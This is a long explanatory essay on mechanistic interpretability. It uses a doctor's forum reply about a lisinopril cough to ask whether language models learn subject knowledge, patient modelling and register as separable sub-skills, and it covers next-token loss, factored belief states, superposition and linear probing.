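# Separate sub-skills inside language models: subject knowledge, patient modelling and writing style

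## What a model must learn to predict a doctor's next word

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Its developers first train it on a large body of text to give high probability to the token that actually follows, a task called the next-token objective. Training on this one task gives models abilities that people tend to learn one at a time. A model can name the side effects of a drug, adjust an answer to a frightened reader, and write in the style of a hospital letter or a forum post. Each of these is a sub-skill, an ability that helps to predict some texts and that an observer can describe separately from the others.

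Researchers can use mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, to investigate whether sub-skills rely on separable parts of the network or share the same parts. This matters for removing one ability while keeping the rest, and for how well a model will handle a familiar subject in an unfamiliar setting.

### A worried patient and half a reply

Suppose a 58-year-old woman writes to an online medical forum. Three weeks ago she started taking lisinopril for high blood pressure, and a vitamin D tablet on the same day. For the past week she has had a dry cough at night. Her father died of lung cancer that began the same way, and she has hardly slept. She asks whether she needs a scan. The first half of a doctor's reply reads: "Hello, and thank you for your query. I can see that this must be frightening. The most likely cause of your cough is the lisinopril.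 Your own doctor can switch you to a different medicine".

The medical knowledge in the example is ordinary. Lisinopril is an ACE inhibitor, a type of drug that lowers blood pressure by blocking an enzyme. The review *Antihypertensives associated adverse events* reports that 5% to 35% of treated patients develop a dry cough, that most of them are women, and that the cough starts between days and several months after the first dose. *Intolerance to Angiotensin Converting Enzyme Inhibitors in Asthma and the General Population* describes the cough as an effect of the whole class that can occur even at low doses, and recommends switching to a different type of drug, an angiotensin receptor blocker.

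Many such exchanges are available on the web. *MedDialog* (2020) contains 257,454 English consultations from two online platforms, and *MedRedFlag* (2026) builds on 51,000 pairs of patient questions and physician answers from a single Reddit forum.

Three words in the reply show what a model needs in order to predict it. "Query" depends mainly on register, the variety of language suited to a situation. "Question" would mean the same, but online consultation services have their own stock phrases. *Small Language Models Learn Enhanced Reasoning Skills from Medical Textbooks* (2024) gives examples from one platform, where doctors often open with "Welcome to Chat Doctor" and close with "Best wishes, Chat Doctor." "Lisinopril" depends on medical knowledge, because the patient mentioned two new tablets and either name would be grammatical. "Frightening" depends on who the patient is. "Annoying"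 would suit most people with a cough, and this patient never says she is afraid, so the model has to infer it from her father's death and her lost sleep. A patient model is whatever a language model infers about the person a medical text concerns or addresses.

Predicting "medicine" requires subject knowledge, patient modelling and a sense of the writer's style. The cough is a side effect of the whole drug class, so a different "dose" would be poor advice. A different "class" would suit a patient who was a pharmacist, and a different "med" would suit a chattier writer.

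### One loss for everything

During training the model receives the true text up to some point, outputs its probabilities, and incurs a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true next token. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, write the loss for a text of T tokens as the average of these penalties:

L = −(1/T) · Σ log p(true token at position t, given all the tokens before it)

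Training then adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, in small steps that lower this average. The table shows the calculation for the four tokens, using invented probabilities and natural logarithms and treating each word as a single token.

| True token | Turns mainly on | Rivals that grammar allows | Probability of the true token | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| query | register | question | 0.25 | 1.39 |
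| frightening | the patient | annoying | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| lisinopril | medical fact | vitamin | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| medicine | all three | dose, class, med | 0.20 | 1.61 |

The average loss is 1.50. If further training strengthens the link between lisinopril and coughing, so that the probability of "lisinopril" rises from 0.50 to 0.90, the average falls to 1.35. If the model instead gets better at reading the patient, so that the probability of "frightening" rises from 0.10 to 0.18, the average falls by the same amount, because both probabilities grow by a factor of 1.8. We therefore can't tell from the loss alone which sub-skill improved.

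The credit for predicting "medicine" cannot be divided among the sub-skills in a unique way, because each one's contribution depends on the order in which they are applied. Suppose the model gives 0.20 to "medicine", 0.30 to "dose", 0.25 to "class", 0.15 to "med" and 0.10 to everything else. Whenever it rules out a token, the remaining tokens share the freed probability in proportion to their own. The model uses medical facts to rule out "dose", then its model of the patient to rule out "class", then register to rule out "med". The probability of "medicine" rises to 0.29, then 0.44, then 0.67, and its penalty falls from 1.61 to 0.41. Ruling out "med" lowers the penalty by 0.41 if it comes last, but by only 0.16 if it comes first.

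This procedure uses no labels for subject, patient or style, and the training text usually has none. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) added labels afterwards, using a language model to define 24 topics and 24 formats for web pages and then training small classifiers to label a corpus of 200 billion tokens. Topic and format were nearly independent, with a normalised mutual information of about 0.10 on a scale from 0 (independent) to 1 (fully redundant). A page's topic therefore reveals little about how its author wrote it. These labels are coarse, apply to whole pages and leave out the reader, but they suggest that web text gives a model many examples of the same subject in different registers.

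Developers of medical models rely on this kind of learning. *Gaokerena* (2026), which describes a family of small Persian models, recommends training on real doctor–patient exchanges because they teach the content, structure and tone of a reply together. According to *Learning Representations through Token Prediction* (2026), researchers still do not fully understand why predicting tokens yields such broadly useful knowledge.

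All of this concerns pretraining, the long first stage. Jurafsky and Martin describe two later stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant. Instruction tuning keeps the same loss but applies it to instructions paired with suitable responses. Preference alignment then trains the model to produce responses like those people accepted rather than those they rejected. These stages can move a model's register far from that of doctors. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a comparison of answers to real questions about drug treatment, physicians wrote a median of 77 words and the chatbot 186, and three evaluators identified the chatbot's answers in 98.6% to 100% of cases. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* found more validation and less directive language in chatbot replies than in physicians' forum replies. A chatbot's manner is therefore poor evidence of what pretraining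 taught the model about how doctors write. Comparing outputs also cannot show whether tuning changed the register and left the medical knowledge alone, because answering that requires looking inside the network.

### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this design in a way that much later work relies on. The network first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, which starts the token's residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its output back in, so the stream at any point is the sum of the original vector and all the outputs so far. After the last layer, the network converts the stream at the current position into probabilities for the next token. An activation is any number the network computes while it processes a text.

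A layer contains attention heads and feed-forward blocks, also called MLP blocks. Attention heads move information between positions. For example, a head can read from the residual stream at "cough" in the patient's message and write to the stream at the point where the doctor is about to name a cause. Feed-forward blocks work on one position at a time. Each block expands the stream's numbers into a hidden layer of typically four times as many units, called neurons, then compresses the result and adds it back to the stream. To predict "lisinopril", attention heads might bring together the cough and the two tablets, and feed-forward blocks might supply the link between the cough and one of the tablets. A circuit is a set of connected parts that causes a behaviour in this way.

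Researchers often look for information in directions, which are fixed vectors in the space of activations. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) defines a feature as the projection of the residual stream onto such a vector. If the stream had only two numbers, 3 and 1, and the direction for "frightened" were (0.6, 0.8), the feature's value would be 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6, which depends on both numbers. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole residual stream, along with the weights that read from it and write to it, without changing the model's behaviour. A direction is therefore a more natural unit there than an individual number.

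### Decodable, used, separable

Three claims about a sub-skill are easy to confuse. The weakest is that it is decodable, meaning that a probe (a simple classifier trained on the model's activations) can predict the relevant property. A stronger claim is that the model uses the information the probe finds. The strongest is that two sub-skills are separable, meaning that a researcher can remove either one with little harm to the other.

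A probe might distinguish frightened patients from calm ones by the activations at the end of their messages, even if the model didn't use that difference. The words "lung cancer" leave traces in the activations whether or not the model uses them later, and the model might predict "frightening" only because that word often follows "this must be". To test whether the model uses the patient's fear, a researcher would replace the activations that encode it with those from a calm patient's message and see whether probability shifted from "frightening" to "annoying".

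Even if a model represents a patient's fear, that representation might be inseparable from its medical knowledge. A single direction in the model's activations could encode both the patient's alarm and the severity of her symptoms, so erasing it would also disturb the model's judgement of what causes a cough. To show that the two are separable, researchers would need to erase the representation of fear and find that the model still names lisinopril as the cause, and separately erase the knowledge of lisinopril and find that the model still responds to the fear.

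In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) explain what researchers can conclude from each kind of evidence, using a model's refusal of harmful requests as their example. If activations at a layer predict refusal, then refusal is decodable there, but the layer may not compute it. If changing those activations changes the refusals, the intervention works under the tested conditions, but the mechanism it acts on may not be the only one and may not matter on new prompts. They also warn that when two properties always vary together in the data, no method that relies on that variation can tell them apart. On the forum, for example, if every frightened patient received a plainly worded reply, a direction for fear and a direction for plain wording would look the same.

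Earlier work did not always make these distinctions. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe a boom in probing between 2016 and 2019 that catalogued many kinds of information in activations. They urge care about what the presence of that information alone can show.

Probes do not reliably show which information a model uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image models that count objects by copying activations from one input's run into another's. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the positions that held objects, but replacing the activations there no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, replacing them flipped the answer, even though probes recovered little about the count. A probe's failure to find information is therefore weak evidence that the model does not use it.

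*Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues, 2026) tested the first two claims on eleven open models and a corpus of hospital discharge summaries. The property was the broad category of the patient's main diagnosis, such as circulatory or respiratory disease, out of 17 categories. Probes identified it well, scoring 0.90 to 0.93 on ten of the models, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers then tried steering, which means adding a direction to the residual stream to change what the model does. Adding the direction for the correct category raised the probability of the correct answer by 0.04 to 0.08 in the five Qwen models, and random directions of equal size had far less effect. In the six Gemma models the gain was at most 0.02, and for two of them the confidence interval included zero. The Qwen results are good evidence that those models respond to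 the direction, but they fall short of proving that the models depend on it in ordinary use, and they leave separability open.

*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) shows that a model can use a representation that is not cleanly separable from others. The experiment shifted Llama 3.1 8B's internal representation of one concept towards another, then applied the same shift to inputs about a third concept that the model had previously answered correctly. The most effective method scored 0.56 for its intended effect, but it also made 21% of the answers about the third concept wrong. This was a demanding test, because the third concept was a close neighbour within the same relation. Medical fact and register are much less closely related, so an edit to one might well do less damage to the other.

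### By neuron, by direction or by layer

Sub-skills could also be physically separate in different ways. The simplest is separation by neuron, where one set of neurons handles medicine and another handles register, so switching off the first leaves the second working. Barez and colleagues report that researchers who inspected older recurrent networks by hand in 2015 and 2016 found single neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets or line length. But they trace the contrary idea, that a network can spread a concept over many neurons, to 1986. A network may hold more features than it has neurons by storing them as overlapping combinations, which is called superposition. Separation by neuron would fail if the same neuron helped represent both "lisinopril" and "query".

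Even if the sub-skills use all the same neurons, they could still be separated by direction. If the directions for fear and for drug effects are at right angles, a change along one doesn't change the reading along the other. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) found that transformers trained on artificial data with several independent hidden causes kept those causes in subspaces at right angles to one another. This arrangement loses no information as long as the causes are independent of each other given the text so far. Otherwise, it makes predictions somewhat less accurate. The forum example does not fully meet this condition, because the cough from ACE inhibitors mostly affects women, so the patient's sex affects how likely the drug is to be the cause. A model that kept patient and pharmacology strictly apart would predict "lisinopril"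 slightly less well.

Separation by layer would mean that the model handles the sub-skills at different depths, for example by retrieving medical facts early and settling the wording late. The depth at which a probe succeeds can be a misleading guide to where the model uses the information. Vaidyanathan and colleagues could read the diagnostic category almost equally well at nearly every depth, but in the Qwen models steering worked best roughly 60% to 85% of the way up. In one of these models, the effect in that band was more than ten times as large as at other depths where the category was just as readable. Some information is also spread across layers. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained a small transformer on an artificial process in which different hidden states often lead to the same next-token probabilities.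 The model's estimate of the hidden state was missing from the final layer, and they recovered it faithfully only when they joined the activations of all the layers.

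## Why one training objective might produce several sub-skills

The next-token objective has no separate terms for medicine, the patient or style, so if a network handles them separately, the reason must lie in the text it learns from. The argument for expecting this separation has three premises: text has hidden causes, such as its subject, the person it concerns and its register; predicting text well requires beliefs about those causes; and representing each cause separately takes far less capacity than representing every combination of them. If these premises hold, a model trained on a single task should develop separate representations of subject, patient and register, though these might share neurons.

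### Beliefs about hidden causes

The first premise is hard to dispute, because the drug, the patient's fear and the platform's stock phrases all shape the doctor's reply, though the text doesn't label them. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu et al., 2023) gives the example of two physicists in conversation. A model needs a good deal of physics to predict their next word, because the physicists' knowledge of physics helped produce it.

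The second premise needs a definition. A belief state assigns a probability to each hidden state that the source of a text might be in, given everything read so far. The theory treats the source as a hidden Markov model, a machine that moves between hidden states and emits a token at each move. When an ideal reader with belief η reads a token x, the new belief is

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (sum of the entries of ηT⁽ˣ⁾)

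Here η is a row of probabilities, and T⁽ˣ⁾ is a table whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that a source in state i emits x and moves to state j. Dividing by the sum makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

A belief state can hold more than the next-token probabilities. Shai and colleagues (2024) use a source that repeats a 0, a 1 and a random binary digit. A reader who joins at an unknown point and sees "01" knows that the random digit comes next. A reader who sees "10" cannot tell whether the 0 was random or the start of a new round. Both readers should give the next digit an even chance of being 0, but the first knows that the digit after that is a 0, while the second should give that a one in four chance.

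A small transformer can keep such distinctions. The same researchers could recover the hidden state of one artificial process only by joining all the layers. That process has 36 belief states. Distances between the model's internal representations closely matched distances between the true belief states (an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), but matched distances between next-token predictions much less well (0.31).

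However, a model may predict well without keeping a compact summary of the past. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) defines a belief state as a summary of the history that is sufficient for predicting everything to come. It points out that next-token training alone does not guarantee one, because attention lets a transformer look back at earlier tokens when it needs them. For example, a model might look back at the words "lung cancer" just before predicting "frightening", without keeping a running estimate of the patient's fear. The premise is therefore safer as a claim about what a model must be able to work out than about what it stores at each position.

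Most of this evidence comes from toy languages. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) used text closer to real writing. Jerpelea had a language model write 400,000 short documents while steering it, at every token, along one of eight unrelated directions. The active direction was the hidden variable, which stayed the same with probability 0.95 at each token and otherwise moved to one of its two neighbours on a ring. Jerpelea then trained a model with 110 million parameters from scratch on the text alone. A probe on this model's activations correctly identified the active direction for 57.7% of tokens. An ideal observer with access to the first model's probabilities reached 76.2%, and guessing would give 12.5%.

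A second model learned from text in which the direction jumped to any of the other seven at random, so it had no ring to learn. It still scored 52% on the original documents. Most of the success therefore came from recognising traces of the active direction in recent words, and a smaller part from having learned how the variable moves. The experiment shows that the belief can be decoded in fairly natural text, but it did not test whether the model uses the belief.

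### The cost of tracking every combination

Suppose a model of medical text distinguishes five specialties, four types of patient and three registers. It could store one joint probability distribution, with a probability for each of the 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 combinations. This takes 59 numbers, because the probabilities must sum to 1 and the last follows from the others. It could instead store separate distributions for specialty, patient type and register, which take 4 + 3 + 2 = 9 numbers.

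Shai and colleagues, in their 2026 work on factored representations, give the general formulas. For N hidden causes, where cause n has d_n possible states:

Joint representation: (d₁ × d₂ × … × d_N) − 1 dimensions

Factored representation: (d₁ − 1) + (d₂ − 1) + … + (d_N − 1) dimensions

The size of a joint belief grows exponentially with the number of causes, while the total size of separate beliefs grows only linearly. Adding a fourth cause with six states, such as the writer's home country, would raise the joint belief from 59 numbers to 359 and the separate beliefs from 9 to 14. Inside the network, the separate beliefs correspond to the subspaces at right angles described in the previous section. However, separate beliefs cannot record that two causes are correlated.

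### When separate beliefs are enough

Tracking the causes separately loses no accuracy when they are conditionally independent, meaning independent given the text so far. Suppose a text is about either heart disease or skin disease, and its writer is either a doctor or a lay person, with all four combinations equally likely at first. The next token is "MI", short for myocardial infarction, a heart attack. The hidden causes stay fixed here, so updating only requires multiplying each combination's probability by the likelihood of "MI" under it and rescaling. The table shows the result for two sets of invented likelihoods, which differ only in the last two rows.

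| Subject and writer | Likelihood of "MI" | Joint belief | Product of separate beliefs | Likelihood after swap | Joint belief | Product of separate beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart, doctor | 0.08 | 0.762 | 0.762 | 0.08 | 0.762 | 0.735 |
| Heart, lay | 0.02 | 0.190 | 0.190 | 0.02 | 0.190 | 0.218 |
| Skin, doctor | 0.004 | 0.038 | 0.038 | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.037 |
| Skin, lay | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.004 | 0.038 | 0.011 |

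With the first set, "MI" is 20 times more likely in a heart text than in a skin text, whoever wrote it. It is also four times more likely from a doctor than from a lay person, whatever the subject. A model can update the two beliefs separately. The probability of a heart text rises to 20/21, or 0.952, and the probability of a doctor rises to 4/5, or 0.8. Their product, 0.762, equals the joint probability of a heart text written by a doctor.

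After the swap, the product of the separate beliefs no longer matches the true joint probability. Perhaps lay people on skin forums often ask for a dermatologist in Michigan, whose postal abbreviation is MI. The token is then evidence of a doctor if the subject is the heart and of a lay person if it is the skin. The separate beliefs are 0.952 for a heart text and 0.771 for a doctor, and their product is 0.735 instead of 0.762. The error is proportionally larger for a lay person with a skin problem, whose true probability of 0.038 falls to 0.011 under separate beliefs. A factored model would at first assign too little probability to the words that such a person writes next.

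The formal condition is that the table T⁽ˣ⁾ for every token is a product of smaller tables, one for each cause. One cause can still influence how another develops, in a chain or a hierarchy, as long as the tables keep this form. Beliefs that start out slightly correlated also drift towards the product form as the reader takes in more tokens. But ordinary text will often break the condition, as the Michigan example does, so it is important to know what a network does when keeping beliefs separate reduces accuracy somewhat.

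### Five hidden factors in a small transformer

Shai and colleagues trained transformers on five artificial sources running side by side. Each source had a three-dimensional hidden state with two free numbers. At every step, three of the sources each emitted one of three symbols, and the other two each emitted one of four. The researchers gave each combination of five symbols its own token, for a vocabulary of 3³ × 4² = 432, plus a start marker. The token itself doesn't show which five symbols it stands for. A joint representation of the five sources varies in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while a factored one varies in only 5 × 2 = 10.

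The main models had four layers, a residual stream of 120 numbers and training sequences of eight tokens. Before training, about 100 dimensions were needed to account for 95% of the variation in their activations. After training, 11 were enough, whereas a joint representation would have needed 135. Because the full joint representation has 242 dimensions and could not fit in a stream of 120 numbers, the researchers repeated the experiment with streams of up to 480. The larger models had enough room for the joint representation but also learned a factored one.

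The researchers checked the angles between the subspaces by varying one source at a time and holding the other four fixed. The five sources took up 14 dimensions when counted separately and 12 when counted together, so their subspaces overlapped only a little. The separation was already present in the vectors that the models assign to tokens before the first layer. A second set of sources, in which each depended on the ones before it, gave the same low number of dimensions.

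In the most informative test, the researchers replaced up to half of the tokens with random ones. A reader of such text never knows whether the latest token is genuine, and this doubt affects the beliefs about all five sources at once, so factoring them into separate beliefs loses information. At every noise level, the models first settled at about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. They stayed there when there was little noise, but with more noise they slowly added dimensions and recovered the lost accuracy.

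Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers have a built-in preference for factoring. Their result also fits a more modest explanation, that separate beliefs capture most of the available improvement in the loss, so training would find them first even without such a preference. Under either explanation, a lack of representational space is not the only reason for factoring. Older recurrent networks showed a weaker form of the same tendency.

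It is uncertain how far this carries over to large language models. The models were tiny, and the data suited factoring unusually well because every token combined one symbol from each source. English words are not built this way. "Query", for example, carries a lot of information about register, a little about subject and almost none about the patient.

### Two variables in pretrained models

Zhang and Marin-Llobet (2026), in *Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models*, looked for factoring in ten existing models with up to 7 billion parameters. Each document had 48 four-word sentences, which switched between English and German every three sentences and between two topics, house and field, every four. The two hidden variables were the number of sentences since the last change of language and the number since the last change of topic. For each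 variable, they found the plane in the activations that separated its values, removed that plane, and trained a new probe on what was left.

A researcher can erase either the language count or the topic count and leave the other almost as readable as before. Removing the language plane cut the probe's accuracy on the language count from 0.897 to 0.426, where guessing gives 0.333, while removing the topic plane lowered it only to 0.888. The topic count was harder to read from the start, with an accuracy of 0.486. That fell to 0.399 without the topic plane and only to 0.481 without the language plane.

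However, the planes were not at right angles. The smaller angle between them averaged 54°, compared with about 80° for unrelated planes, and each plane carried some information about the other count. Shifting activations within a plane changed the probe's answer in 94% of cases, but the one shift that the researchers tested on the models' output had no consistent effect on whether English or German came next. The output did depend on the position in the switching schedule, so the models must represent something about it that this shift did not change. Pretrained models thus seem to factor such variables approximately, at least in what a probe can detect, but sentence counts are very different from a model of a patient.

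### Skills as discrete units

Factoring describes what a trained model holds, while an older proposal concerns the order in which a model learns. Michaud and colleagues suggested in 2023 that prediction breaks down into "quanta", pieces of knowledge or skill that a model either has or lacks entirely. In their account, models learn the most useful quanta first, and larger models perform better because they learn more of them.

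The proposal was meant to explain scaling laws, the regular way loss falls as models and datasets grow. If the k-th most useful quantum helps on a share of tokens proportional to k^−(α+1), then the loss of a model with the first n quanta exceeds the lowest possible loss by an amount proportional to n^−α. For one family of language models, Michaud and colleagues measured an α of about 0.083. At that rate, doubling the number of quanta removes only about 6% of the loss that further learning could remove. The curve is smooth because it averages over many small jumps. On a toy task with 500 subtasks, networks learned each subtask abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss fell smoothly.

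The results for language were less clear-cut. Loss fell at one particular model size for some tokens but at several sizes for most, which Michaud and colleagues took to mean that most tokens depend on several quanta. "Medicine" in the doctor's reply would be such a token. The researchers also grouped tokens by how each one would change the network's weights, and many of the groups corresponded to a recognisable skill, such as continuing a numbered sequence. The group sizes followed a power law with an exponent of −1.24. The predicted exponent was −1.08, and they put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. They said their riskiest assumption was probably that everything a model learns is discrete.

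Later work kept the idea that networks learn skills in stages but weakened the claim that skills are independent units. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) attributes the apparent independence of skills to timing. Weights that serve common skills change much faster than weights that serve rare ones, so a network largely finishes learning one skill before it begins the next. Skills can then look independent during training even if the network has no separate parts for them. *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025) reports that some narrow skills depend on others, so a network sometimes has to train on broad data to learn them at all. It also reports that skills are often not confined to a set of components that a developer could keep while deleting the rest.

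*Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat, 2026) revises the account of the order in which networks learn skills. It proposes that the time a network needs to acquire a skill is proportional to κ/p, where p is how often examples require the skill and κ is how hard it is to learn given the skills already in place. Minniti and colleagues tested a toy task with simple functions and composite functions built on them, varying how often the composite ones came up. When both kinds were about equally common, the network learned the simple functions first. When the composite functions were five times as common, it learned most of them directly, before the simple ones. A different mix of data can therefore produce a different internal organisation of the same skills.

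The same researchers recovered 13 candidate units from a small transformer that turns numerals into English words. They built a second model from these units, and it agreed with the original on 84.7% of predictions. They have not yet tried the method on natural language. Discrete-skill accounts give good reason to expect that a model learns sub-skills such as medical knowledge and register at different times, but little reason to expect that they sit in different parts of the model.

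### Interference and the case for dedicated neurons

The argument for separate locations is that they prevent interference between features. If the directions for two features overlap, a reading of one picks up part of the other. Suppose the direction for cardiology is (1, 0) and the direction for formal register is (0.6, 0.8). A formal letter about a tax refund would then score 0.6 on cardiology. This error would raise the model's loss, so training should push the two directions apart. The surest way to avoid such errors is to give each feature its own neurons, though under some versions of the argument this should happen mainly where certain tokens occur in only one kind of text.

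Small models offer some support. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of superposition theory by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), describes one model in which training balances each feature's benefit against the interference it causes. The most important features each get their own dimension, those in the middle may share dimensions, and the model drops the least important. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly describes rare features as natural candidates for sharing, and says that frequent or safety-critical ones may need cleaner directions.

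However, two features that share a dimension interfere only when both are present. Suppose one dimension holds two features, with positive values for cardiology and negative values for dermatology. A unit that passes positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero can recover the cardiology value perfectly, and a second unit with the sign reversed can recover the dermatology value, as long as the text concerns only one of the topics. If each topic independently appears in 1% of texts, both appear in only 0.01%, so the model halves the storage for these features while interference rarely causes a mistake.

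Shi and colleagues describe the same trade-off using three features in two dimensions, spaced 120° apart. The readings are exact when only one feature is active. When all three are equally active, their directions cancel, so no readout can distinguish this case from one in which all three are absent. Sharing dimensions therefore causes more error the more often features occur together.

Applied to the doctor's reply, this reasoning suggests that areas of subject knowledge will overlap with each other more than with style. Cardiology and dermatology can share dimensions with little interference because few texts need both. Sharing between cardiology and register would cause more interference, since every text about the heart is also written in some register. Another result in the survey supports this prediction. In the toy model that trades importance against interference, sharing helps only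 for features whose variation comes mostly from rare, large values. A feature that is usually zero and otherwise +1 or −1 with equal chance meets this condition if it is active on fewer than a third of inputs. Most specialties would meet it, but formality has some value in every sentence, so it would probably need its own dimension. This extends toy results to real text, and nobody has derived it for a full language model.

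Correlated features complicate the pattern. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) describes small networks that compress lists of the words found in internet texts. When features tended to occur together, the networks placed them in overlapping directions, and the interference between them helped to reconstruct each one. If cardiology appears mostly in hospital letters, a model may benefit from representing the two in overlapping directions. Wettig and colleagues found that topic and format are nearly independent across the web as a whole, which limits this benefit, but a particular specialty could be much more closely tied to one kind of document.

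These results concern storage, but the neurons in a feed-forward block also have to compute. Shi and colleagues report that computing in shared neurons is far more demanding than storage. The number of sparse features a layer can store may grow exponentially with its width. For certain families of logical tasks, the number of outputs a fixed-depth network can compute grows no faster than about the square of its width, which still allows many more outputs than neurons.

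Researchers disagree about whether training finds solutions in which neurons do several jobs at once. In 2025 one team trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a simple function to each of 100 inputs, and its low loss suggested that it had found such a solution. A 2026 reanalysis traced this advantage to an unintended mixing of the inputs in the training target, and the advantage disappeared without the mixing. When another team trained a network on the unmixed task with the usual squared error, it learned the function for half of the inputs and did not learn it for the rest. Interference may therefore be a better reason to expect dedicated neurons where a network computes than where it only stores information.

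### Separate directions in shared neurons

Even if training removes all interference between subject and register, making their directions perpendicular, the two features can still share neurons. For example, in a pair of neurons whose activations are measured from their averages, cardiology might have the direction (0.8, 0.6) and formal register the direction (−0.6, 0.8). Their dot product is 0.8 × (−0.6) + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0, so neither feature affects the reading of the other, even though both neurons respond to both features.

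Because the model represents cardiology and register in perpendicular directions, erasing everything along (0.8, 0.6) removes cardiology and leaves the register reading unchanged. Switching off the first neuron instead affects both. A text with a cardiology value of 1 and a register value of 0 has activations of (0.8, 0.6), which become (0, 0.6). The cardiology reading falls from 1 to 0.36, so some of the subject survives, and the register reading rises from 0 to 0.48, which makes a neutral text look formal.

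Neurons can also mix features when a model has enough room to keep them separate. Shi and colleagues describe models wide enough to give every feature its own direction, in which the random starting weights still led several features to share a neuron. A neuron that responds to both cardiology and formality is therefore weak evidence that a model has run out of room, and no evidence that it confuses the two.

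Shai and colleagues measured subspaces of the residual stream, where the choice of axes is arbitrary, so their result is about directions rather than individual neurons. A model could keep subject, patient and register in factored directions while most of its neurons take part in all three. The overlap in neurons between different kinds of task has to be measured.

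## Reading a sub-skill from a model's activations

To find out whether a network has a sub-skill, researchers usually start by training a probe on its activations. A high score shows that the probe can decode a property from the activations, but it doesn't prove that the model has the sub-skill. The probe may have learned to do the task on its own, the answer may already be clear from the words of the text, or the model may never use the information.

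### Training a linear probe

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, used a mostly standard procedure to probe for a chatbot's representation of its user. To get conversations in which the user's traits were known, they had two language models, GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat, role-play users of a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status. This produced 13,900 conversations. The researchers fed these to Llama-2-Chat-13B, a chatbot with 13 billion parameters, and added an unfinished sentence such as "I think the age of this user is". They recorded the residual stream, a list of 5,120 numbers, at every layer for the last token of that sentence.

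A linear probe turns such a list x into a probability:

p = σ(w · x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products and a constant b, and converts the total to a probability between 0 and 1. In the earlier example of a two-number stream, the weighted sum for "frightened" was 2.6. With b = −2, the total is 0.6 and the probability of a frightened patient is 0.65. Training adjusts the probe's weights w and the constant b until the probe gives high probability to the correct labels, while the language model's weights stay fixed. A penalty on large weights makes the probe less likely to fit chance patterns in the data.

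The test uses texts left out of the probe's training. Chen and colleagues trained their probes on 80% of the conversations and tested them on the rest. At the best layer, accuracy ranged from 0.94 for gender to 0.98 for age. Picking the best layer using the test conversations inflates these scores a little.

The split between training and test data also matters, because a probe can succeed by recognising a topic that appears in both. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) trained probes to distinguish German texts written by people from AI-written counterparts. He kept each human text and all the AI versions derived from it on the same side of the split. When he shuffled the labels within these groups, the probes' performance fell to chance. For comparisons between models, he probed each model at two thirds of its depth.

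### Probes that learn the task themselves

Given enough examples, a flexible probe can learn almost any task from activations that merely identify the words. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. Their main example was labelling words by part of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it wherever the word occurred, so "cough" might always count as a preposition. A probe can do well on this task only by memorising which label goes with which word. They then computed:

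selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

On ELMo, an older language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points, so its slightly higher accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Probing ELMo's first layer gave 0.6 points more accuracy than probing its second but 5.4 points less selectivity, perhaps because word identity is easier to read from the first layer.

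That explanation also points to a weakness of the method. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random labels comes only from the probe. The paper's prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on a random-label task, which made it look like the least selective of the probes compared and contradicted the paper's other evidence.

A control works best when it matches the shortcut that a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would recover an answer when transplanted. Early positions succeeded more often, so a probe could score well by recognising the position. The controls therefore shuffled the labels among activations at the same position. On a scale where chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1, the real probes beat these controls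 by an average of 0.28 on a Llama model and 0.26 on a Qwen model. Similarly, if frightened patients mostly write on one forum, a probe for fear could score well by recognising the forum, so a researcher could shuffle the labels within each forum.

### Words that give the answer away

A control task with random labels doesn't detect when a probe relies on a real but superficial pattern. If a probe for cardiology responds to the word "lisinopril", it is using a real correlation, but one that a program could learn by counting words.

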